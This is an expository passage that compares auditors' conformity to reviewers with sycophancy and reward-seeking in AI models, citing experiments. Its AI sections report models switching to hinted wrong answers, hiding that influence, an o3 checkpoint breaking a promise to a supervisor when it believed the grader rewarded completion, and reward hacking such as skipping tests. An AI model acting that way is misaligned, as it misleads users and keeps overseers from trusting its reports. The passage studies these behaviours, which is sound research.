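The effect of task structure is even less certain. In the unadjusted final beliefs, the gap between credence and skepticism was 5.4 points on the margin task and 6.0 on the supposedly protected purchasing task. With the same adjustment for starting beliefs, the gaps are about 7.5 and 3.3 points. The adjusted gaps differ in the predicted direction, but groups this small could easily differ by that much by chance.

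The hint may also have been weaker in the purchasing task, which would have given the two groups of auditors less reason to reach different judgments. Duh and colleagues asked the auditors to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far the manager trusted the client's explanation. The credence and skepticism groups' ratings differed by 1.3 points on the margin task and by 0.9 on the purchasing task.

It would matter if structure protected auditors' judgments, because auditors decide how much detailed testing to do partly from their evaluation of the client's controls. A biased evaluation can weaken the work that follows. A biased view of a margin is less serious if auditors then test the account in other ways. This experiment is weak evidence that clear rules leave less room for pleasing a reviewer, though the idea is plausible.

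Duh and colleagues also had 54 auditors in control groups, who either had no reviewer or did not know the reviewer's preference. The published results include how much pressure these auditors felt but not what they concluded about the client, so readers cannot tell whether the credence manager made auditors more trusting than usual, the skeptical manager made them less trusting, or both.

### What auditors look for and what they list

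A reviewer's preference could also change which evidence auditors examined. Turner (2001), in *Accountability Demands and the Auditor's Evidence Search Strategy*, had auditors assess whether a client could collect the money its customers owed. Auditors whose manager preferred to trust the client examined fewer pieces of evidence than those whose manager preferred skepticism. They also looked for evidence that followed directly from the client's explanation, which Turner calls a client-prompted search. For example, if a client says customers are paying late because of a new billing system, an auditor might read about the billing system and never check whether the customers are short of cash.

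Turner also asked some auditors to state a belief and others to choose an action. Those who chose an action examined fewer items and spent less time on each. In many experiments, auditors judge only how likely an explanation is, so they may examine more evidence than they would if they had to decide what to do.

The 2016 experiment by Duh and colleagues examined a similar question with 78 auditors, also at a Big 4 firm, who had three to five years' experience. The client made game players, and the amount its customers owed had changed substantially. The auditors received an analysis of how old the debts were, replies from customers, later cash receipts and the client's explanation. They rated from 1 to 10 how well the explanation accounted for the change, then listed all the evidence they had considered. Two people sorted the listed items by whether they supported or opposed the client's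 explanation, and their sorting agreed closely.

In half the experiment, auditors expected a face-to-face review in which they would answer the manager's questions, and in the other half they expected to answer them by e-mail. The table gives averages for the rating and the number of items each auditor listed.

| Form of review | Manager's preference | Auditors | Rating of the explanation | Supporting items | Opposing items |
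|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Skepticism | 13 | 5.85 | 0.85 | 2.46 |
| | Unknown | 12 | 5.83 | 1.25 | 1.92 |
| | Credence | 13 | 6.92 | 2.85 | 0.08 |
| E-mail | Skepticism | 13 | 5.46 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| | Unknown | 14 | 5.21 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| | Credence | 13 | 6.38 | 1.38 | 0.38 |

In the face-to-face lists, the 13 auditors with a credence manager gave a total of 37 supporting items and 1 opposing item, while the 13 with a skeptical manager gave 11 supporting items and 32 opposing ones. All 26 auditors had the same information about the client.

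Some of the opposing evidence was important. Across all the groups, the most common opposing item was that the client had changed its credit terms, which might mean customers were less likely to pay. The next most common was that the company's sales had grown while its market share fell, which might mean some of the sales were false. A partner who read only the credence auditors' lists would have seen almost no evidence of this kind.

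The judgments differed much less, by about one point on the ten-point scale. An average rating of 6.9 leaves considerable room for doubt, yet the credence auditors listed almost no reasons for doubt. The lists were therefore probably more one-sided than the auditors' beliefs. The auditors may have been choosing evidence to justify an answer to a particular manager, although Duh and colleagues had asked them to list everything they considered.

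Duh and colleagues did not observe how the auditors searched for evidence, although they describe their results as a difference in evidence search. The auditors were given the evidence and wrote their lists after making a judgment. An auditor with a credence manager may have overlooked the fall in market share, decided it was unimportant, or noticed it and left it out. Turner's finding is better evidence that a reviewer's preference changes what auditors examine, while the 2016 lists are better evidence that it changes what they record.

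### Reviewing by e-mail

The lists became less one-sided when auditors expected an e-mail review instead of a face-to-face one. The share of listed items that opposed the client's explanation fell from 74% to 57% under skeptical managers and rose from 3% to 22% under credence managers. When auditors did not know the manager's preference, the share was about 60% with either form of review. The judgments did not follow this pattern, and the gap between the credence and skepticism groups was about 1.1 points with face-to-face review and 0.9 with e-mail review.

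Duh and colleagues had predicted both results. They argued that an e-mail exchange puts less immediate pressure on auditors, who therefore make less effort to select evidence that suits the manager. They expected auditors to still give the manager a welcome conclusion, because that takes hardly any effort. The auditors reported feeling somewhat less accountable under e-mail review, averaging 6.7 out of 10 compared with 7.4 face to face.

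But e-mail review also produced much shorter lists. Auditors who knew the manager's preference averaged 3.1 items face to face and 1.7 by e-mail. The lists may have become more balanced partly because auditors put less work into them. Duh and colleagues adjusted for the total number of items and still found the effect, so shorter lists probably don't explain all of it. They also cite Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield (2004), who found that auditors expecting a face-to-face review spent longer on their workpapers and produced better ones. A firm that moved its reviews to e-mail to reduce conformity could get more balanced but less thorough files.

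It is also uncertain whether e-mail caused the change. The researchers ran the experiment during the firm's training, with face-to-face review in one session and e-mail review in another. Any other difference between the sessions, such as the time of day or how tired people were, could have affected the lists. This weakens the comparison between forms of review, but not the comparison between credence and skepticism within a session.

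Another analysis gives the pressure explanation some support. Duh and colleagues divided the auditors into those who felt more accountable and those who felt less. Among auditors who felt more accountable, those who thought the manager trusted the client listed more supporting evidence and less opposing evidence. There was no significant relationship among the others. But this is only a correlation, and the group that felt more accountable probably contained more people from the face-to-face session.

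The result for judgments is uncertain. With about 13 auditors in each group, the data are compatible with e-mail review having no effect on the gap in judgments or removing it entirely. A larger experiment with both forms of review in each session could settle this fairly cheaply.

### When auditors do not know the manager's view

Turner found that auditors who did not know the reviewer's preference generally behaved as if the reviewer were skeptical. The 2016 experiment had a similar result in face-to-face review. Auditors who did not know their manager's preference gave almost the same ratings as auditors with a skeptical manager, and both groups listed many more opposing items than auditors with a credence manager.

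Duh and colleagues asked their participants how much they felt the manager trusted the client's explanation. On a ten-point scale, the average was 4.9 for the skeptical manager, 8.7 for the credence manager and 7.1 for the unknown one. The auditors with the unknown manager apparently thought the manager was fairly trusting and still looked for problems, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they did so because they assumed an unfamiliar manager was a skeptic.

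In what Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism, people anticipate objections because they don't know their audience's view. *Elevating professional scepticism* (Gong, Kim and Harding, 2014) tested this with auditors' judgments about unexpected changes in accounts. Participants who felt more pressure to account for their work were more self-critical, but only when they did not know their superior's preferences. The researchers controlled who knew the preferences but only measured the pressure people felt, so the pressure may not have caused the self-criticism. Conscientious people might feel more pressure and also be more self-critical.

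Ying and Patel's *The Influence of Partners' Views on Chinese Auditors' Judgments* reports an experiment with practicing auditors in China in 2015. Auditors whose partners put little emphasis on skepticism were significantly less skeptical than those who did not know their partners' views. Auditors whose partners put great emphasis on it were no more skeptical than those who did not know, possibly because auditors are already cautious when they don't know what a partner thinks.

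The experiments themselves may partly explain this asymmetry. Participants know that researchers are studying their judgment, which could make them more careful than they are at work. If so, a manager who asks for skepticism might help more in practice than in an experiment.

*An Empirical examination of antecedents to Chinese auditors' judgments of professional scepticism* (Ying, 2016) gives more detail on the same research, which took place at two local firms and two Big 4 firms. Ying also studied final-year accounting students in China and Australia. Students who thought of themselves mainly in terms of their relationships with others were more skeptical than those who thought of themselves as independent. Ying attributes this to the first group caring more about pleasing their superiors and working more rigorously to avoid criticism. If that is right, wanting to please a superior can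 improve an audit, as long as the auditor doesn't know which answer the superior wants.

Ying, Patel and Dela Cruz (2022), in *The influence of partners' known preferences on auditors' sceptical judgements*, found that partners' preferences had a stronger influence on auditors who felt more social pressure. An average effect may therefore include auditors who hardly change their judgments and others who change them a great deal, and a partner can't easily tell which kind prepared a particular file.

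### Pressure, instructions and information

These results show that auditors respond to what they hear about a manager, but they don't always show why. The credence manager in both of Duh's experiments wanted auditors to trust the client and also to save time. In Turner's experiment, the credence reviewer was concerned about auditors spending time looking specifically for evidence that contradicted the client. An auditor who examines fewer items may be trying to flatter the reviewer, or may be following an instruction about how to use the firm's hours. The audit may suffer equally in both cases, but a firm that wanted to prevent the harm would need to know whether to change its reviewers' opinions or its budgets.

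A wish to save time does not explain the face-to-face lists in the 2016 experiment very well, because auditors who only wanted to finish early would have written shorter lists. Auditors with a credence manager listed an average of 2.9 items, close to the 3.3 listed by those with a skeptical manager, but the contents were nearly opposite.

The manager's opinion might also contain useful information. A manager who says that a client's explanations are credible may have worked with that client for years. An honest preparer should give such an opinion some weight, as in the earlier example of unpaid customer bills, so some of the movement in these experiments could be reasonable. This applies especially to Tan, Jubb and Houghton's supervisors, whose risk assessments were opinions about the same question the auditors had to answer. It applies less to the missing evidence in the 2016 lists, because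 a manager's trust in the client does not change the fact that market share fell.

Neither of Duh's experiments had a correct answer, so the results can't show which manager led auditors to better judgments. A skeptical manager could cause auditors to reject a true explanation and waste time on unnecessary tests. This is usually less harmful than accepting a false explanation. To measure how often each mistake occurs, an experiment would need some cases with known errors and some without any.

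The groups were also small, with 11 to 16 auditors for each combination of conditions. In samples of this size, estimates that reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate the true effect. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, because several researchers found the same direction with different cases.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of pressure to please a manager from the effect of the information in the manager's opinion. Some auditors would hear the opinion and expect that manager to review them, while others would hear the same opinion but expect review by someone else whose views they did not know. If both groups shifted equally far toward the opinion, they would probably be treating it as evidence. If only the first group shifted, the cause would be the prospect of the manager's review. Neither of Duh's experiments included the second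 group.

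## When the reviewer's opinion changes how the evidence is read

An auditor whose manager trusts the client may write a favorable file despite thinking the client's explanation is weak. Another auditor may read the evidence with the same manager's opinion in mind, come to believe the explanation, and write an identical file. Social psychologists call the first response public conformity and the second private acceptance, and *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) uses both terms in a study of AI models.

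The first auditor knows what the file leaves out and could admit it to an inspector, so a firm might change that auditor's behavior by rewarding candor. The reward would have little effect on the second auditor, who has nothing to admit and is already being candid.

Most experiments in which auditors know the reviewer's preference don't show whether a changed rating reflects a changed belief or a wish to please. Researchers can better distinguish the two by asking people to rate each piece of evidence separately while they are still making up their minds.

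### Measuring distortion

People who lean toward a conclusion tend to read new evidence as favoring it, even before they have decided. Psychologists call this predecisional distortion. The evidence still influences which option people prefer, as it should. DeKay (2015), in *Predecisional Information Distortion*, attributes the distortion to people's wish for a coherent picture and to automatic mental processes that make the pieces fit together.

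To measure distortion, researchers need to know how the evidence looks to someone with no leaning. In *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014) measured it in 139 UK family physicians. The main group read about patients whose symptoms had two possible causes, such as diabetes or depression for a patient with fatigue. The first three facts pointed strongly to one diagnosis, which the researchers chose at random. The physicians then rated how far each new fact supported each diagnosis, and after every fact they said which diagnosis seemed more likely. A control group rated the same facts in scrambled order, each apparently about a different patient, so these physicians had little chance to form a leaning.

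In an audit version with invented numbers, auditors learn that a bank has extended a struggling client's loan by six months, and they rate this fact from 0 (the client will fail) to 10 (the client will survive). The control group, which sees the fact on its own, gives an average rating of 5.0. Auditors who already lean toward survival average 6.2, and those who lean toward failure average 4.4. Distortion is the distance from the control group's average, and it is positive when it is toward the rater's own leaning. It is 1.2 points for auditors leaning toward survival and 0.6 for those leaning toward failure, or 0.9 on average if these two groups are the same size.

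Distortions this small can add up. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking the client has a 60% chance of survival, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and then reads six facts that really favor neither side. If the auditor treats each fact as 1.3 times as likely for a client that will survive, the odds become

$$1.5 \times 1.3^6 \approx 7.2$$

or a probability of about 88%. An auditor who starts at 40% and distorts equally in the other direction ends at about 12%. They have read the same six facts, which should have left both of them where they started.

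If the 60% came from a partner who knows the client well, the auditor may have been right to start there. The mistake is to count the partner's opinion again when interpreting each later fact.

The physicians in Nurek and colleagues' study underrated support for the diagnosis they thought less likely by an average of 0.9 points on an 11-point scale. They overrated support for the leading diagnosis by only 0.2 points, which could easily have been chance. An auditor who behaved like them would play down a missed loan payment more than exaggerate the importance of a new loan. According to DeKay, the two kinds of distortion are about equal in consumer choices.

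Physicians in the control group disagreed considerably about the same facts, so the "undistorted" rating is only an average and can't show that a particular physician misread a particular fact. In a second study, Nurek and colleagues compared each physician's ratings with the same physician's ratings under control conditions, a month apart, and found similar results.

Distortion can have large consequences. DeKay reports that changing the order of the same information typically shifts the share of people who choose an option by 20 to 30 percentage points. Distortion also persists when researchers pay people for accuracy. People who were only pretending to read the evidence a certain way would then have a reason to stop, so most distorted readings are probably sincere.

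### Distortion in auditors

Auditors distort evidence even when no reviewer has given an opinion. In *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, Russo, Meloy and Wilks (2000) compared auditors with salespeople, whose profession depends on conviction. According to the publisher's announcement, *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (INFORMS, 2000), 90 auditors from KPMG and 76 salespeople from a drug company each made three decisions. One came from their own work. The auditors prioritized their responsibilities to two clients, and the salespeople chose which of two physicians to visit. The other two decisions were about restaurants for a business dinner and about dry cleaners.

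The auditors and the salespeople both distorted the information substantially, though the auditors did so less. Distortion was almost as great in professional decisions as in other decisions. Making people accountable for their decisions, much as a supervisor's review does, reduced distortion somewhat among the salespeople but not among the auditors.

Russo and colleagues suggest that the auditors acted as if they were always accountable. That would explain why they distorted less to begin with, but it would also mean that telling them to expect a review would not reduce distortion further. Telling them might also fail to help because people seem unaware of distorting information while they do it, which makes the distortion hard to correct. None of the three decisions was about whether a client's accounts were right, so distortion in real audit work could be larger or smaller.

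*Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review* (Wilks, 2002) tested whether knowing a partner's view changes how auditors evaluate evidence. Audit firms were moving toward reviewing work while it was in progress, so subordinates learned their supervisors' views sooner. In a going-concern task, some auditors learned the partner's view before they evaluated the evidence, and others learned the same view afterward. Those who learned it before rated individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with the partner's view, and their going-concern judgments were closer to it.

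Both groups in Wilks's experiment knew the partner's opinion by the time they made their final judgment, and they had the same reason to please the partner. Neither that knowledge nor the wish to please easily explains why the group that learned the opinion earlier agreed with it more. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the opinion changed how auditors interpreted what they read than a simple comparison of auditors with different managers would be.

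Some doubt remains because the late group had already rated the evidence, so part of the gap could come from defensive bolstering of those ratings. Auditors in the early group could also have deliberately shaded their item ratings to support a conclusion they had chosen to please the partner. But people distort information about dry cleaners even though they have nobody to please, so at least some of the early group's distortion was probably sincere.

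In a second experiment, Wilks tested whether auditors anticipate this effect. The auditors expected subordinates to agree with supervisors' views, but they did not expect more agreement from subordinates who had learned those views earlier. A partner who gives an opinion at the planning meeting and reads the same opinion in a subordinate's memo a month later may therefore discount the agreement a little, but probably not enough. The obvious remedy is for partners to give their opinions later, but those who don't see the problem have little reason to do so.

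Accountants do not always defer to a supervisor's opinion. In *The effect of accountability on the evaluation of evidence*, Hatfield (2000) studied staff accountants who evaluated evidence on a tax question. They went against their own initial opinion and confirmed the supervisor's only when the supervisor's opinion favored the client. If they had simply wanted to please the supervisor, they should have deferred whether or not the opinion favored the client.

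This pattern may be weaker in an audit, because tax accountants usually advocate for their clients and auditors are not supposed to. But the client also pays for the audit, and a partner who wants to accept the client's figures may persuade the staff more easily than a partner who wants to challenge those figures.

Accountability by itself seems to have little effect on how auditors weigh evidence. In another experiment, audit seniors completed a going-concern task and an evaluation of internal controls, and accountability had no overall effect on how important they thought each piece of evidence was. On the going-concern task, accountable seniors did give more importance to both positive and irrelevant evidence. But importance ratings can miss distortion, because an auditor may rate a loan default as very important and still find it less alarming than someone with no leaning would.

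### AI reasoning that bends toward an opinion

Researchers can test how someone's opinion affects an AI model's answers by asking the same question many times, with and without that opinion in the prompt as a hint, because the model carries no memory from one attempt to the next. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, sort the answers into three main types. A "resistant" model keeps its original answer despite the hint, an "aligned" model agrees with the hint but would have given that answer anyway, and a "motivated" model switches to the hinted answer. Someone who reads only the hinted response may be unable to tell whether it is aligned or motivated, just as an audit partner can't tell from a favorable memo what the auditor would have concluded alone.

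Sometimes a model starts from the suggested answer and works backward. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4." The model wrote a solution with an intermediate value of 0.8, and an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had produced this value to reach 4.

The influence can also be more gradual, which is closer to predecisional distortion. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)," where B was wrong. They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a response that chose the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They then cut the written reasoning off after the first sentence, the second, and so on, and had the same model continue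 from each fragment 100 times with the hint removed.

The longer the borrowed reasoning was, the more often the model finished with the professor's answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint affects which facts the model recalls, how it presents them and whether it goes back to check. The word "Wait," which often comes before a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

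This is like a new auditor taking over a half-finished memo and reaching the partner's conclusion from it, without ever having heard the partner's opinion. Each step was plausible enough that the model did not immediately reject it, even without the hint. Macar and colleagues chose cases where the hint influenced the answer without being mentioned, so the study shows how such cases unfold but not how common they are.

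Images make it easier to separate the evidence from the reasoning about it. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models on pictures of clocks, pathology slides, mathematical figures and social scenes. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly by itself, then added a user's claim that a wrong answer was right. When the claim came in the same message as the question, the rate at which models switched to the wrong answer ranged from 17% (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) to 60% (Mistral Small 4), averaged over five wordings of the claim. A bare assertion swayed the models more than an appeal to authority or to what other people thought.

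On the clocks, the first error in the written reasoning was most often in the model's report of what the picture showed. This looks very much like an auditor reading a bank letter differently after hearing from the partner. But the five models had read only 57 clocks correctly in total, and the judges agreed less on where the first error was than on whether the reasoning was sycophantic.

Islam and colleagues also tested whether the distorted reasoning caused the wrong answers. On three of the models, they took questions where the model had given in to every kind of pressure and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, leaving the user's claim in the prompt. This corrected 79.2% of the answers to the mathematical questions but only 31.4% of those on the pathology slides, so the distorted reasoning caused much of the error in mathematics.

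Many of the models' "correct" answers on pathology were probably guesses, which may explain the low figure. The questions were yes-or-no, and without any pressure the models got between 79 and 99 of 150 right, when guessing would have got about 75. Restoring the reasoning behind a guess gives a model little support for keeping its answer. It is also reasonable for a model that is close to guessing to give weight to the user's opinion, so not all the switching on these slides was a failure.

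Writing out its reasoning often keeps a model from adopting a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, but it can also supply arguments for that answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that four of them abandoned when the prompt attributed a wrong answer to a Stanford professor.

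| Model | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% | 21% |
| o3-mini | 22% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16% | 25% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only one of the six models that did worse with reasoning. When reasoning strengthened a model's lean toward the suggested answer, Feng and colleagues often found contradictions, calculation errors or invented facts in that reasoning. On questions with no correct answer, the arguments became one-sided. The length, sentence structure and tone of the reasoning hardly changed, so a reviewer would have to check the content to notice these problems.

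More recent models also follow other people's answers, within limits. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on choosing between two words for a sentence. When the model often used both words, one other participant's answer shifted its choices by an average of 22 percentage points, and ten participants' answers shifted them by 49. When the other participants chose a word that fitted very badly, the models' choices hardly changed. Opinions apparently have the most influence when more than one answer is reasonable, as is the case in most audit judgments.

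### Whether the model admits the influence

If a model said when it had followed an opinion, a reviewer could decide how much weight the opinion deserved, but many models don't say so. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites an earlier test with six kinds of hints, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. When a sycophantic hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in their reasoning 53.9% of the time.

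That percentage depends heavily on how the responses are classified. Young reports that different automatic methods barely agreed about sycophantic hints when classifying the same responses. Classification is difficult partly because a model can mention an opinion without admitting that it mattered. For example, it may write that the user prefers B and then argue for B on other grounds.

A reviewer who reads only a model's final answer will usually not learn that there was a hint. In a simpler keyword search covering all the kinds of hints, about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of their final answers did.

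Young suggests that the models recognize the influence and suppress it in their answers. This may sometimes be true, but leaving the hint out of a short answer could also be ordinary summarizing. And if a hint works by biasing many small steps, as in Macar and colleagues' experiment, there may be no single step at which the model could report having used it. Similarly, people who distort evidence don't seem to notice that they are doing it.

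### What a model believes

It is harder to test whether a model believes what it reports, but researchers can examine its internal activity as well as its text. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that a user's stated opinion registers several layers before the model retrieves an answer, then biases which answer it retrieves. Switching off the few components that carry the opinion greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy mostly intact. In these cases, the model does not seem to reach the right answer first and then hide it.

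When the user only asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, different components of the model suppress that answer and promote a new one. This is more like an auditor who backs down when challenged, so the same model may yield to users through more than one mechanism.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models medical exam questions with a wrong answer attributed to someone at one of four ranks, from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. Higher ranks had more influence on the models. When the wrong answer was attributed to the physician, the models correctly answered only 15% to 34% of the questions they had got right without it.

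Joswin and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that predict the correct answer from a model's internal activity. When the physician's hint changed the answer of one model, Gemma 2 9B, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers conclude that the hint erases the correct answer from the model's internal activity.

This conclusion probably goes too far. On these questions, the model would have chosen the correct letter without the hint, so the probes may have been detecting its upcoming choice instead of its knowledge. Their accuracy would then collapse whenever the model switched answers. One of the researchers' examples also counts against erasure. Gemma correctly wrote in its reasoning that a patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, then chose the physician's option, which listed it as high.

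Internal activity can still help detect influence. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes could predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would switch to the hinted answer, about as well as a small AI monitor that read the complete reasoning afterward. The initial lean does not determine the final answer, since Feng and colleagues found that it could strengthen or reverse as the reasoning went on. Finding the hint inside a model also does not prove that it had an effect, because Mirtaheri and Belkin could often recover the hint even when the model had resisted it.

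It is more direct to ask the model for a probability. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) compares the probability a model states from the evidence alone with the one it states after learning its possible actions and their payoffs. Some of the difference is random variation between attempts, which the researchers measure separately. If the typical change is 15 percentage points and random variation alone produces 9, the excess is √(15² − 9²), or 12 points. The same comparison would work with a reviewer's opinion in place of the payoffs, and would resemble the control-group method for people.

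A stated probability is still a self-report, which can differ from the model's behavior. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that persuasion changed GPT-5's stated beliefs in up to 72.7% of cases, depending on the technique, while its behavior changed by about the same amount whichever technique was used. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), researchers told AI agents to hold a belief and placed them in a group that seemed to disagree with it. The agents voiced the group's view 64% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. This shows that models can say one thing after being told to believe another, but a belief assigned in a prompt may be only a role.

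Even a sincere change in a model's view may be short-lived. If the reviewer's opinion appears only in the prompt, a new conversation without it starts from the model's original answer. An auditor who has come to share a partner's view, however, may bring it to the next client.

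## AI models that act on what they believe the grader rewards

In the audit experiments, researchers told auditors different things about a manager and compared their work on the same client. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, ran a similar experiment on AI models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), they gave copies of a model different beliefs about its grader and compared the copies' work on the same programming tasks.

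Researchers wanted to measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary test results can't reveal this, because a model that cares about the grader's score and one that cares about the developer's wishes will do the same thing as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Similarly, when a staff auditor tests inventory carefully under a skeptical manager, an audit partner has trouble telling whether the auditor cares about the inventory or only about pleasing the manager.

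The two kinds of model behave differently when the grader rewards something other than what the person giving the task wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives an example with a partly trained version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

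### Planting two beliefs at once

The simplest way to run such an experiment would be to describe the grader's preference in the prompt, much as Duh and colleagues described the manager to their auditors. But a model may not believe the description, or may recognize it as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style.

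Højmark and colleagues therefore planted the beliefs through training. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where the grader had a certain preference. They trained the model they were studying on these documents so that it would treat the preference as background knowledge. The documents never described AI models acting on the preference, because the model might then have copied that behavior.

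Most of the preferences were about Python programming style, where neither option is more correct than the other. For example, a programmer can put text in single or double quotation marks, and can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension.

Planting a single belief would not be enough to show that a model is trying to please its grader. Suppose researchers teach a model that its grader rewards double quotes, and its use of them rises from 50% to 75%. The model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users probably like double quotes too and be trying to please the users. Seeing so many documents about double quotes may also have just made them more salient to the model.

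The second possibility complicated preliminary experiments. Højmark and colleagues trained models to please one party, then planted documents that attributed a preference to one party at a time. The models' behavior shifted about equally whichever party held the preference. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favored list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. The audit experiments are similarly ambiguous because a manager's opinion can also be information about the client.

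The solution was to plant two opposing preferences in each copy of the model. In the first copy, the grader *G* wants a feature *f*, such as double quotes, and another party *D*, such as the users, wants its opposite, ¬*f*. In the second copy, the preferences are swapped. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use the feature:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

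The table shows the calculation for three invented models.

| Model | Double quotes when the grader wants them and users don't | Double quotes when users want them and the grader doesn't | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans toward the grader | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
| Leans toward users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Nearly always writes double quotes | 95% | 95% | 0 |

A general preference for double quotes raises both rates equally, so it doesn't affect the gap between them. A positive gap can also no longer be explained by the model guessing that users share the grader's taste, because it has learned that they don't.

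For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), before subtracting. Otherwise, a model that already uses a feature most of the time would have little room to show a preference. On this scale, a change from 40% to 70% (about 1.25) is nearly equal to a change from 90% to 97% (about 1.28).

### The gap grew during o3's training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Højmark and colleagues used four checkpoints of o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to make it more capable, before any safety training. None of them is the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

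The experiment had four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law that the researchers expected to matter least. The researchers trained 36 copies of every checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features of programming style, and two directions for each feature. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

On average, the model sided with the grader more at the late checkpoint than at the early one, whether the opposing party was the users, the leadership or the EU. When two of those parties conflicted with each other, the gap changed comparatively little. This is good evidence that training did not just make the model more responsive to everyone's wishes.

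The increase was clear on short Python problems. On a set of longer exercises that more closely resemble real programming work, the gap grew for some pairs and was uncertain or slightly negative for others. The researchers don't know why, but the model may have recalled the planted documents less often on the longer exercises.

Later checkpoints might also have been better at learning the documents' contents, or might have recalled them more often because they reasoned at greater length. Højmark and colleagues checked these explanations and found that they did not adequately account for the growth. But all four checkpoints come from a single training run, so the experiment can't show how much the growth would vary between runs.

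### Honesty that depended on the grader

Højmark and colleagues also planted beliefs about honesty, since quotation marks hardly matter to anyone. One copy of the model was led to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other was led to believe that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished by any means. Both copies then received a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

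| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded task completion rather than honesty roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68.

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise close to 87% of the time before the researchers planted any documents, so the documents in which the grader rewards task completion barely changed its behavior. The copy given documents in which the grader rewards honesty nearly always kept its promise, even though those documents described a leadership that preferred finished work. The model could evidently behave honestly, but whether it did depended on what it thought would score well.

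At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of promise-breaking well below the original. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. Shifts like this are why they compare the two copies with each other rather than comparing one copy with the original.

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so chance variation between answers has little effect on it. But a single trained copy made all 300 attempts, which is more like testing one auditor 300 times than testing 300 auditors. The same copies showed a similar pattern on a second task, where the model faced penalties unless it falsified a report to a regulator.

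### Models whose loyalty was known

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python problems, the method always identified the party each version was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the users wanted the opposite style.

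The method did less well on the other three sets of tasks, where the version trained to please users scored as slightly favoring the grader. The researchers attribute this to the training, because gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and the user-pleasing habit had taken hold least firmly. That is plausible, but it makes a gap near zero weak evidence of whom a model would rather please. Changes in the gap seem more reliable, since even the user-pleasing version had moved toward users compared with the original model.

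Another check used two models that Redwood Research, a separate AI safety organization, had trained to reward-hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model might mark difficult software tests to be skipped. A model that hacks in many different ways is probably paying attention to its grader, but a model can learn one trick as a narrow habit without being a reward-seeker. A reward-seeker can also behave well if it thinks good behavior scores best.

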